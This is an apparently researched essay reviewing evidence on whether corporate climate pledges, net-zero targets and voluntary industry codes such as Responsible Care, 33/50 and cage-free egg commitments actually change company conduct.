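The evidence on executive pay is mixed. In the study of 2,417 announcements, some companies whose shares fell at the announcement still cut their emissions relative to revenue, but the cut was significant only where executives' pay depended partly on environmental or social results. Ioannou and colleagues found that paying people for results weakened the link between a target's difficulty and its completion. These findings don't strictly conflict, since the first concerns whether emissions fell and the second how much difficulty mattered. Neither proves that bonuses cause cuts,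 because a board that already intends to cut emissions has less reason to object to a bonus tied to them.

### Why targets disappeared where the rules were stricter

In countries that made environmental disclosure mandatory, 256 of 750 companies (34%) let their targets disappear, compared with 64 of 291 (22%) elsewhere. Companies met their targets 57% of the time under mandatory disclosure and 71% of the time without it. Countries with a carbon price showed the same pattern.

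Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies under scrutiny may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it in public. Or companies not subject to these laws may report successes that a check would disprove, in which case the 71% is too high. The wording of the laws may also matter, since the 2023 version notes that they did not necessarily require companies to report on their targets. A law that covers emissions but not targets makes a missed target easier to expose but lets the company stop mentioning it.

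These simple comparisons between countries are weak evidence that disclosure laws cause disappearances, because the countries also differ in their industries and legal traditions. Countries with greater press freedom had fewer failures and disappearances, and companies that received more news coverage of their emissions also let fewer targets disappear. That fits the idea that publishing information does little unless people read it.

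Some companies had a respectable reason for dropping a 2020 target. Hyundai Motor told CDP that it had replaced its target with ones for 2030 and 2050, to match its government's plans and the Paris Agreement. As a group, companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions by about as much as those that met theirs, so some of them were not hiding failure.

The Finnish airline Finnair is a harder case. It had promised to cut its emissions intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020. In its 2019 report, having got 54% of the way, it admitted that the target looked "unreachable". The next year it did not report the outcome. Its new targets, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, both sound stronger than the old one.

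Companies sometimes replace an emissions target with one that has a higher headline percentage but a later deadline, so that it requires smaller cuts each year. Replacing a 20% cut in five years with a 30% cut in ten, for example, lowers the average yearly cut from 4 percentage points to 3. In *Set & Done?*, Callery and Kim (2025) study this practice as a form of deception. According to Fordham Now, a university magazine, their sample was 546 companies between 2011 and 2019. In a summary for the Journal of Management Studies, they report that companies that changed their targets in this way increased their emissions significantly more in the near term.

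Media scrutiny of a company's climate record made such changes less common, while pressure from shareholders, through climate resolutions or large long-term holdings, made them more common. Callery and Kim attribute the shareholder effect to investors looking mostly at the headline number, so that pressing a company for a better number can improve that number and nothing else. An old target can be compared with its replacement by dividing each promised cut by the years allowed to achieve it.

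### Targets due in 2025

Nobody seems to have published a count yet of targets that ended in 2025, like the one for 2020. This is not surprising, since investors received the 2020 results in October 2021, and Jiang and colleagues did not publish the final version of their study until January 2025.

Evidence so far suggests that many 2025 targets changed before they fell due. Salvador (2026), in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, reports on a Harvard database of targets that US-listed companies set between 2000 and 2024. Of the companies that had announced an emissions target, 83% revised one before its deadline. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target, 15% raised it and 44% left its level unchanged, though companies may have moved the date. The number of companies with climate targets also fell from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024. These figures cover targets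 with different deadlines, so they don't show how many 2025 targets companies met.

Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025) found that the world's 30 largest food and agriculture companies had about as many climate targets as before, but were dropping or delaying short-term ones while long-term pledges became more common. In October 2026 BusinessGreen reported on a study by WBCSD, a business association, which found that almost all companies set sustainability targets but fewer than half explained poor performance. Shell did report on its 2025 interim target, reaching only the very bottom of the target range.

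The 2025 results may be harder for outsiders to follow than the 2020 ones. CDP told Columbia News Service that it had removed a public search function that gave free access to a small number of companies' answers, although it still licenses the data to academics at a discount. Its agreement with Jiang and colleagues also prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. A customer who wants to know whether a particular supplier dropped its 2025 target will probably have to find the supplier's old sustainability reports and compare them.

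## Net-zero pledges that are not yet due

In its *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), Net Zero Tracker counted 1,246 large listed companies with net-zero targets, three times as many as in 2020. Many of these targets are for 2050, so it will be decades before researchers can trace the results as Jiang and colleagues did for the 2020 targets. Outsiders who need to judge a pledge sooner can look at its wording, where the company invests, whether it has a plan, and what it does once the pledge starts to cost something.

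### Specific and vague wording

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used a language model called ClimateBERT to sort companies' climate commitments into specific and vague ones. They trained it on about two million paragraphs of news, research abstracts and company reports, then ran it on 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the roughly 1,500 large listed companies in the MSCI World share index. They chose annual reports because the law holds companies to these more strictly than to sustainability brochures.

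The model finds passages that state a climate commitment or action and labels each one specific if it gives something measurable and vague if it does not. The cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are vague, so a report with 20 commitments, 12 of them vague, scores 0.6. Bingler and colleagues write in a summary for investors that climate commitments in the reports grew by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while vague commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones.

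Bingler and colleagues also compared companies in the same sector and year. Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that presses selected companies to cut emissions. Those companies scored 0.06 lower on the index, or 0.04 lower after allowing for differences in their finances, which means four to six fewer vague commitments in every hundred. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD, a set of recommendations on what to tell investors about climate risk, scored nearly 0.04 higher. In an earlier paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), the same researchers had concluded that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk.

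Companies could declare support for the TCFD for free, so even careless ones had reason to do it. Investors who keep asking questions are harder to satisfy with a signature. But the investors chose which companies to press, so those companies may already have differed from the others.

The link with emissions is weaker than the published summary suggests. Companies with a higher index did not increase their emissions significantly faster over the whole period, but they did from 2017 to 2020, mainly when the count included emissions by suppliers and customers. This comparison also pairs each year's index with the change in emissions that same year, so it doesn't show that vague wording predicts later emissions. Companies with a higher index did have slightly more environmental controversies the following year, again more clearly after 2017. Companies in the middle of controversies also wrote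 more vaguely, perhaps because they were trying to repair their reputations.

Vague wording is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't proof of bad faith. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, applied the index to 50 of the largest companies in the euro area. The median rose from 0.550 to 0.592 after the European Union made detailed sustainability reports compulsory. The law is unlikely to have made companies less sincere. Bax and colleagues suggest that legal caution or templates may explain the rise, and they warn that they had only one year of data under the new rules and no control group.

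A company can also improve its score by deleting vague commitments, without promising anything new. If the company with 12 vague commitments out of 20 deletes ten of the vague ones, its index falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The index also doesn't measure whether companies are copying one another's language, as *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) points out.

A specific target may still require very little of a company. The fashion company Shein has a measurable 2030 target that allows it to more than double its emissions from 2021 levels, according to an op-ed by the NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation.

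Unscripted speech may be more revealing than text. Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, in *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (first posted in 2022, revised in 2026), studied calls in which managers present results and then answer investors' questions, at 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024. When managers talked about climate more than their company's size, sector and other characteristics would predict, the company tended to cut its emissions afterwards. Managers' spontaneous answers predicted cuts best. In a 2024 version of the paper, prepared remarks stopped predicting cuts after the Paris Agreement of 2015, when climate became a standard topic in them. Improvising an answer about a plan that doesn't exist is harder than reading out a paragraph written by a communications department.

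### What banks did with their lending

Most of a bank's emissions come from the companies it lends to, so its loans are a direct test of its pledge. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021, promised to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050. They had to set 2030 targets for the most polluting sectors, publish their progress and have a third party check the targets within four years.

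Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tracked alliance members' loans using European Central Bank records, which cover nearly all bank lending to companies in the euro area. Of 331 banking groups, 34 had joined the alliance. Their loans to the sectors they had targeted fell by 20% from 2018, but The Japan Times (2024) reported that loans from banks outside the alliance fell by just as much.

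A more careful version of this comparison also accounts for lending to other sectors. Suppose that after joining, a bank cuts its loans to oil companies by 20% and its loans to everybody else by 5%, a gap of 15 points. If the gap is only 5 points at banks that didn't join, the pledge may account for the other 10. Sastry and colleagues estimated this difference between gaps. In their strictest version, they compared loans from members and non-members to the same company in the same year, so that a company wanting to borrow less did not distort the result.

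| What alliance banks might have changed | Change compared with other banks | Effects the data rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to the sectors they had targeted | About zero | A cut of more than 2.7% |
| Worldwide lending to mining, oil and gas | No reduction | A cut of more than 4% |
| Interest rates charged to targeted sectors | 0.02 percentage points lower | A rise of more than 0.05 points |
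| New customers in targeted sectors | 3 percentage points more likely | Not stated |
| Borrowers with an approved climate target of their own | No increase | Any increase |

Companies that borrowed from alliance banks did not cut their emissions significantly more than other companies, and the banks did not speed up their financing of renewable power after joining. These findings weaken a defense a bank might offer for lending to polluters, that the loans pay for cleaner equipment.

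Joining raised the banks' overall MSCI rating by more than half a notch on average, and their environmental score by 0.77 on a 10-point scale. Banks with a lot of polluting business had the most to gain from a better image, and they were more likely to join. In 2018, before the alliance existed, future members had 1.39% of their worldwide lending in mining, oil and gas, compared with 0.47% at other banks.

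The data stop in 2023, only two years after most of the banks signed, and some banks may have planned to act nearer to 2030. Banks outside the alliance may also have copied its members, which would hide part of the alliance's effect. Still, if the pledge had begun to constrain the banks that signed it, the effect should have appeared in at least one of these comparisons.

Evidence from poorer countries is more favourable. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) draws on interviews with 644 chief executives and heads of credit at banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives reported greener lending practices than those that hadn't, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments.

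This doesn't contradict the European result, because the two studies address different questions. A pledge can help outsiders identify banks that were already greener without changing how any bank behaves. The second study also found that environmentally minded companies tended to borrow from committed banks nearby, which is consistent with the pledge helping like-minded banks and borrowers find one another. Among the large European banks, the pledge neither identified greener lenders nor made lenders greener. However, the bankers in poorer countries described their own practices, while the European figures come from loan records.

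### What oil companies invest in

An oilfield approved today may still be producing in the 2050s, and it loses value if its owner stops selling oil. So approving new fields is a better deal for a company that plans to drop its net-zero pledge than for one that plans to keep it. Spending on wind farms or hydrogen makes more sense for a company that plans to keep its pledge, provided that it wouldn't have made the same investment for profit anyway.

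The International Energy Agency estimated that the oil and gas industry put about 2.5% of its capital spending into clean energy in 2022, and that four European companies (Equinor, TotalEnergies, Shell and BP) accounted for more than half of that. These companies were spending more on the transition than their rivals, so their pledges carried some information. But clean energy was a small share of spending even for them. At Shell, investments that included low-carbon energy made up less than a tenth of the total in 2025. BP's February 2025 plan allots about $10 billion a year to oil and gas and $1.5–2 billion to its low-carbon businesses.

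These figures are better evidence of what companies will do in the next ten years than of what they will do by 2050. A company could invest in oil now and change course in the 2030s, but it would then have to write off fields it had only recently paid for, and its managers would know that when they approved the investment.

### Whether there is a plan

Net Zero Tracker checks whether companies' targets meet seven minimum criteria, including interim targets, published plans, yearly reporting, coverage of suppliers' and customers' emissions, and conditions on the use of carbon credits. In its *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, 90 of 1,245 companies with targets (7%) met all seven. A year later the share was 11%, or about 137 companies. Over the same year, the share with some kind of implementation plan rose from 69% to 78%.

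The criteria mostly establish that a document exists and covers the right subjects, and a company can hire consultants to write one whatever it intends to do. In 2025, the NewClimate Institute and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch examined 20 multinationals more closely and found that none had credibly committed to changing its core business in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The two assessments aren't fully independent, because the NewClimate Institute also produces the Net Zero Stocktake with its partners, as EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026) notes. The difference between 11% and none comes largely from the stricter test in the second assessment.

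A plan is more informative when it includes expensive steps that outsiders can see. The clothing retailer H&M has promised to cut its emissions by 56% by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity throughout its supply chain, and it has published detailed figures on its suppliers' energy use. Shein has promised renewable energy only for its own operations, but its supply chain accounts for 95% of its emissions. Yet the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), the main body that checks corporate climate targets, approved both companies' targets.

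The emissions figures a pledge starts from also need checking. IIASA's *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026) reports that accounting choices alone can change a company's reported emissions by roughly a factor of two. A company that halves its reported emissions may therefore have changed only its accounting method, unless it has recalculated earlier years with the new method.

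SBTi has also given companies a short deadline to submit net-zero targets for approval. About 1,000 companies in one of its campaigns had promised to do so, and in 2024 SBTi marked the promises of 239 of them as removed because they had missed the deadline. Microsoft and Unilever were among the 239, although both kept nearer-term targets that SBTi had already approved. By January 2026 more than 10,000 companies had approved targets of some kind, according to SBTi (2026).

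This deadline gave outsiders a result decades before 2050. About three quarters of the companies completed the fairly modest task of writing a target that met the rules. But only companies that had volunteered a commitment to SBTi could be publicly marked as failing, so the mark is evidence of a broken promise, not of worse emissions than others in the industry.

### When a pledge starts to cost money

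In 2020 BP promised to produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. Prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and BP made a record underlying profit that year. In February 2023 it reduced the promised cut to 25%. Two years later it dropped the cut and planned to produce 2.3–2.5 million barrels of oil and gas a day in 2030, compared with about 2.6 million in 2019. It also lowered its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year. Murray Auchincloss, then chief executive, said BP had gone "too far, too fast".

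BP could afford its 2020 pledge more easily in 2023 than when it made it, but producing less would also mean giving up more profit. A pledge to leave oil in the ground costs little when oil is cheap, as it was in 2020, so the price rise of 2022 was the first serious test of whether BP's pledge bound the company.

Shell changed its targets less. In 2024 it lowered its 2030 target for cutting carbon intensity from 20% to a range of 15–20% and dropped its target of a 45% cut by 2035, but kept its target for 2050. A company that drops its interim targets but keeps its net-zero target can still appear in every count of net-zero targets. Net Zero Tracker found that 92% of the governments and companies it follows had the same or a similar target status in 2026 as in 2025. When it looked at the interim targets, coverage and wording of the 50 largest listed companies, it found that more had weakened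 or dropped targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024 and especially among banks and oil companies.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance came under pressure before its 2030 targets fell due. In 2022, some members threatened to leave over strict rules on phasing out coal, oil and gas. After Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024, six large American banks left, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed, according to Terra Daily. The departures came as some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025)). The alliance also loosened its rules in its last months. An article in Leasing Life complains that it gave up the 1.5°C goal and only recommended that members set targets, where before they had to set them or explain why they hadn't. The alliance closed on 3 October 2025, after a vote by the remaining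 members (Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025)).

A bank may have left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) only to avoid a lawsuit, since it could keep its own targets without being a member. The banks' later actions are therefore better evidence of their commitment than their departures. Wells Fargo, one of the six American banks that left, abandoned its net-zero target for lending in February 2025, along with its 2030 targets. Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts* reports that several Southeast Asian banks said they were still committed to cutting the emissions they finance. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reports that leading banks were scaling back or withdrawing climate policies by October 2026.

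Some banks have retreated by replacing firm language on net zero and fossil fuels with less precise wording, or by adding exceptions, according to the TPI Centre (2025), which assesses companies' climate policies for investors. Comparing a company's current text with its earlier text avoids much of the trouble with the cheap talk index, because each company serves as its own baseline.

Technology companies have faced a different pressure, the demand for electricity from AI data centres. Google promised to halve its emissions from their 2019 level and to reach net zero, both by 2030. Its 2025 environmental report put its 2024 emissions 51% above the 2019 level, so it would have to cut them by about 17% a year for six years to meet the first target. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and its 2025 report put emissions 23% above the 2020 level. Its energy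 use had risen by 168%, but it kept most of that growth out of its reported emissions, partly by buying clean power.

Neither Microsoft nor Google withdrew its pledge in those reports. Both would rate far above BP if judged by their current pledges, though their emissions had moved away from their targets. But Microsoft and Google were still paying for clean power while BP was reducing its low-carbon spending, and that difference matters more than which company had changed its published pledge.

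### Can ambitious talk change conduct?

In 2013 the communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended "aspirational talk", in which companies promise more than they currently do. They argued that announcing an ideal can help bring it about. Employees can cite the promise in arguments over budgets, managers may come to see it as part of the company's identity, and critics can hold the company to it. If people punish every gap between what companies say and what they do, companies will promise only what they have already done.

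The argument is plausible and a good reason not to treat an early gap as proof of deceit. A company that has just promised to reach net zero in 2050 is bound to fall short of it today. Dzieliński and colleagues also find that climate talk comes before emissions cuts, which fits the argument. But managers who have already approved a cleaner factory have good reason to talk about it, so the talk may reflect a plan it did not help cause. The study's finding that energy companies cut emissions only over longer periods has the same two explanations.

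The bank study is a better test, because it compares changes at banks that made a promise with changes at banks that didn't. Members of the alliance had a detailed public standard that journalists and campaigners could quote, but it had no visible effect on their lending for the first two years. Aspirational talk might take longer to work, or work better inside a company whose own staff set the goal than in an international alliance of banks.

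The aspirational argument is a much weaker defense of a company that lowers its promise when the gap between promise and conduct becomes embarrassing, because the promise was supposed to put pressure on conduct and lowering it removes that pressure. People who accept the argument should therefore be patient with Google and Microsoft for a while, but should object more strongly than a cynic would when a bank replaces firm wording with loose wording.

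### Telling honest revision from retreat

Companies that set 30-year targets in 2020 could not have foreseen the war in Ukraine, the rise in interest rates that made wind farms more expensive, or the growth of AI. A company that never changed its targets would be ignoring what it had learned. But a company that is backing out of its pledge will give the same reasons, so it is hard to tell from one that is responding to new information.

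When a company drops a pledge because circumstances changed, the kind of change matters most. A steelmaker that planned to use clean hydrogen can't keep its promise at any reasonable price if nobody is selling any. In 2023, BP could still produce less oil, but had found that doing so would cost it more profit than it had expected. If higher profits from a harmful product excuse a company from its promise to sell less of it, the promise applies only when the product is less profitable.

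Spending after the revision is the next thing to check. A company that still wants the result but can't meet the date should move the date and keep paying for the work, while one that also cuts the budget has probably changed its mind. BP fails this test. Shell's reduced range for 2030 is ambiguous, since it had never put much of its money into low-carbon energy.

Outsiders can also compare how often companies raise and lower their targets. If companies set targets at their best guess and revised them honestly, good news should sometimes lead them to promise more. Solar panels and batteries, for example, became much cheaper than most forecasters had expected. But in the Harvard database of US-listed companies, nearly three times as many revisions lowered a target as raised one. Part of the imbalance may be innocent, because companies often set optimistic targets and many of them met the same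 bad news in the same years. The comparison is therefore better for showing that some companies are retreating than for identifying which ones.

A company that revises its target honestly can make its case easy to check by publishing the old target beside the new one, calculating both by the same method, and explaining the change well before the deadline. Few companies have much reason to do this voluntarily. Net Zero Tracker plans to release a tool in early 2027 that records changes to companies' climate commitments, so outsiders would not have to find the old versions themselves.

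## Industry codes: companies that signed compared with those that did not

Nobody can know how much oil BP would have planned to produce without its 2020 pledge. The effect of an industry code is easier to study, because some companies sign it and others in the same business don't. The longest record comes from American pollution programmes of the 1990s. Since 1987, US factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the government every year, whether or not they have signed anything.

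### Why signers differ before they sign

Comparing the two groups is better than looking at signers alone, but it can still mislead because companies choose whether to sign. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment gives up little by signing, and its emissions will fall with or without the code. A company with dirty plants and a bad reputation has the most to gain from looking respectable, so it may sign too.

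Suppose that a code adds 5 percentage points to signers' emissions cuts, and that non-signers cut their emissions by 20%. If the signers are companies that would have managed 30% anyway, they cut 35%, and the code seems to have added 15 points, three times its true effect. If they are struggling companies that would have managed only 10%, they cut 15%, less than the non-signers, and the code seems to have made things worse although it helped. Economists call this the selection problem, and most of the disagreement about industry codes is over how well researchers have dealt with it.

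### Responsible Care and toxic pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls later showed that Americans blamed chemical companies in general, and by 1990 only 14% had a favourable opinion of the industry. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had expelled no members for poor performance.

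In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 chemical companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic substances 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. Then they compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry that year.

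Dirtier, larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, who sped up after 1990 while members kept improving at about their old pace. The industry's totals alone would make the program look like a great success, because toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compares each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between companies. In this test, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The test is weak here because only the few companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the effect of membership. The result is not evidence that the programme helped, but it is a reason to be cautious about saying that it did harm.

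Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to deal with selection. An instrument is something that makes a company more likely to sign but has no other effect on the pollution being measured. They illustrate this in an earlier version of the study with the chemical company Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana may then become a member for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Comparing plants that became members this way is a little like comparing plants that joined by accident.

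Membership in the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase equaled nearly four years of reductions. The estimate assumes that companies do not transfer cleaner processes between plants, for example from a Dow plant in New Jersey to one in Louisiana, but companies sometimes do. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no average effect in most of its tests and a 7–9% increase in air pollution intensity in several others. Neither version found that members' pollution fell on average.

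King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership worked as insurance. After an accident, a member could point out that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders who could not tell good members from bad ones had less reason to press any of them.

### Fewer accidents, and what outside certification added

Responsible Care did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents, but even that implies savings of $180 million a year.

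The likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A promise to prevent explosions is close to what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing. Once the association had spread knowledge of how to prevent accidents, members had their own reasons to use it.

Critics had long blamed the lack of outside checks for the programme's failure to reduce pollution. In 2002 the association announced that it would require them, and all members had to pass independent audits of their headquarters and plants by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme before and after this change and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification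 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no detectable effect.

These results don't rule out a modest effect, but the audits had an obvious weakness. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, not that it polluted less. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), an early draft of the emissions study, the law covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Much of what the auditors checked was therefore already compulsory. Outside verification helps most when the verifier measures the promised result, and Responsible Care had never promised a particular result.

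### 33/50: a target with public figures

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the opposite approach, asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995 but leaving the method to them. The agency invited more than 8,000 companies to join the 33/50 programme, and almost 1,200 did. It promised not to penalise anyone who refused or failed, but companies' yearly reports to the government made the results public.

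The EPA declared the programme a success after participants had cut their releases by 51% and other companies by 38%. Even if the programme caused the whole 13-point gap, participants would have made most of their cut without it. The EPA also measured from 1988, so companies received credit for three years of reductions made before it asked them to join.

Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, used data on about 20,000 plants to ask what happened after the programme ended. They compared the change at participants' plants with the change at others, and estimated these reductions:

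| | During the programme | After it ended (1996–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 targeted chemicals | Up to 66% | A further 20–30% |
| Other chemicals that companies had to report | Up to 27% | Up to 60% |

During the programme the targeted chemicals fell much more than the others, as they should if the pledge made a difference. The later figures are harder to interpret because they show a large fall in chemicals that nobody had promised to cut. Hoang and colleagues think that companies had learned ways of producing less waste and kept using them, and participants did report more changes of that kind. But the fall would also be expected if the companies that joined were getting cleaner anyway.

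Other researchers have studied 33/50 with similar data and disagreed. Among the earlier studies that Vidovic and colleagues review, some found that the programme cut emissions substantially and others found no such effect. The disagreement has lasted for decades even though the target was clear and the emissions data were public, which suggests how hard the selection problem is.

### Early and late joiners

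Outsiders may learn more from when a company signs than from the fact that it signed. Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and electric utilities to limit greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2000. The industry wanted to avoid regulation, and the department told utilities on its website that an effective voluntary effort might make a law unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment and could leave at any time without penalty.

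Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, grouped 132 large utilities by whether and when they joined a voluntary agreement. Sixty-two joined at a ceremony in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiation, 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined. The early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than the utilities that stayed out, with a relative cut of 14.1%. The late joiners did no better than the utilities that stayed out. For all participants together, the relative cut was 1.6%, which was not significant.

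The size of the early joiners' cut is doubtful. In the paper's illustration, an average utility that joined early would go from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a fall of 70%, not 14.1%. The ranking of the groups is easier to believe, because early joiners had already invested more in pollution controls than late joiners or non-participants. They were also more visible and operated in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws.

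The late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined. By the time they joined, refusing to sign had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not signed. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had pledged almost half of the cuts the United States had promised at the 1992 world environmental summit. A utility that signed after this could expect the programme to look successful whatever it did.

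In Spence's terms, joining Climate Challenge separated companies reasonably well at the start but pooled them later. A company that helps to write a code while others are still hesitating has probably thought about the cost. But the evidence is thin, with only 21 late joiners, and a late signer may have been small or slow to hear about the programme.

### Codes that can expel members

A trade association has few ways to punish a member besides expulsion, because competition law stops it from organising boycotts or raising a rival's costs, and members can resign. Lenox and Nash looked at whether the threat of expulsion matters by comparing who joined four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that dirtier companies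 tended to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that kept dirty companies from joining in large numbers had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

With only four programmes, any other difference between the industries could explain the pattern, and Lenox offers the link to expulsion only as a likely explanation. The link makes sense because a company that expects to fall short of the code has less reason to join if it may be publicly expelled. An expulsion rule can therefore improve a code's membership even if the association rarely uses it, provided it has used it at least once.

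The chemical industry preferred to press companies privately. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the industry association set a 1999 deadline for members to adopt every practice, began giving the names of laggards to a committee of its board, and in 2000 decided to rank its 191 members on some measures and show the ranking to all of them. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. But outsiders, who might have treated the laggards differently, did not see the names.

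In 2012, after a series of articles in the Chicago Tribune, a group of legislators asked the association to expel three makers of flame retardants, accusing them of using deceptive tactics against state bills to restrict the chemicals. The association answered that Responsible Care was "primarily an industry performance measurement and reporting initiative", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Legislators urge ACC expel flame retardant firms*. The programme's name suggests a much broader commitment.

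### A promise to everybody

Some joint pledges are too general to break. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement in which 181 signatories committed to run their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. The association's 1997 statement had put shareholders first.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) reports that only one of the 48 that answered said its board of directors had. Boards normally approve major policy changes, so the executives probably did not think they were making one. Bebchuk and Tallarita's *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022) reports that the governance documents of more than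 100 of these companies still mostly put shareholders first, and that directors' pay still depended heavily on the share price.

When shareholders asked about the statement, many companies replied that they already worked this way and did not need to change anything. A company that had always treated its workers well could honestly give this answer, but a company that intended to do nothing could give it too. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared signatories with other companies in the same industries and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often. Signing was free, like declaring support for the TCFD's climate recommendations, and did not commit companies to any figure.

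### Cage-free eggs

Campaigners for farm animals have had more success with a narrower promise. From about 2015 they pressed restaurants, hotels, food manufacturers and supermarkets to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated date, often 2025. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups led by the Humane League, publishes each company's pledge and deadline. In 2024 it reported that companies had met about nine in ten of the pledges due by the end of 2023.

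This figure comes from campaigners who want their campaigns to look effective, and it rests largely on what companies report. But the campaigners gain nothing by overlooking a broken pledge, since they put pressure on other companies by exposing laggards. The figure also counts a hotel group and a giant supermarket chain equally, which makes the record look better than a count of eggs would. McDonald's finished switching its US restaurants to cage-free eggs in early 2024, ahead of its 2025 deadline. The supermarket chain Kroger replaced its promise of 100% by 2025 with one of about 70% by 2030. In 2024 about four in ten American laying hens lived outside cages, far fewer than companies needed to keep all their promises for 2025.

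Three features probably explain why so many companies kept their word. First, buying eggs is simple, and a company either has a cage-free supplier or doesn't. Second, the cost is modest. In an American trial on a working farm, published in 2015, cage-free eggs cost about a third more to produce, which adds a few cents to a breakfast sandwich. Third, campaigners return when the deadline passes, and protest if necessary. Supermarkets have a harder time because their customers see the price of the eggs, which may help explain why some of the biggest retreats came from them.

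The record has no comparison group, however. Some of these companies would have switched anyway, because California and Massachusetts banned the sale of eggs from caged hens and because some customers wanted the change. The pledges still seem to have had an influence, since campaigners often won them from companies that had shown no earlier interest in hens. Campaigners also chose many of the companies, which weakens one of the usual doubts, that signers selected themselves.

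### What gave some codes force

The nuclear power industry arguably has the best example of a code that worked without being law. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. There were few companies and they hardly competed with one another, so a safer plant did not lose customers to a cheaper one. Chemical companies were more numerous and competed more with one another.

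Andrew King later said that effective codes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, use clear and impartial checks, and have a way to revise the rules (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The egg and nuclear cases fit the first two points well. The certified version of Responsible Care had impartial checks but no outsider ready to act on poor results, and it seems to have changed little.

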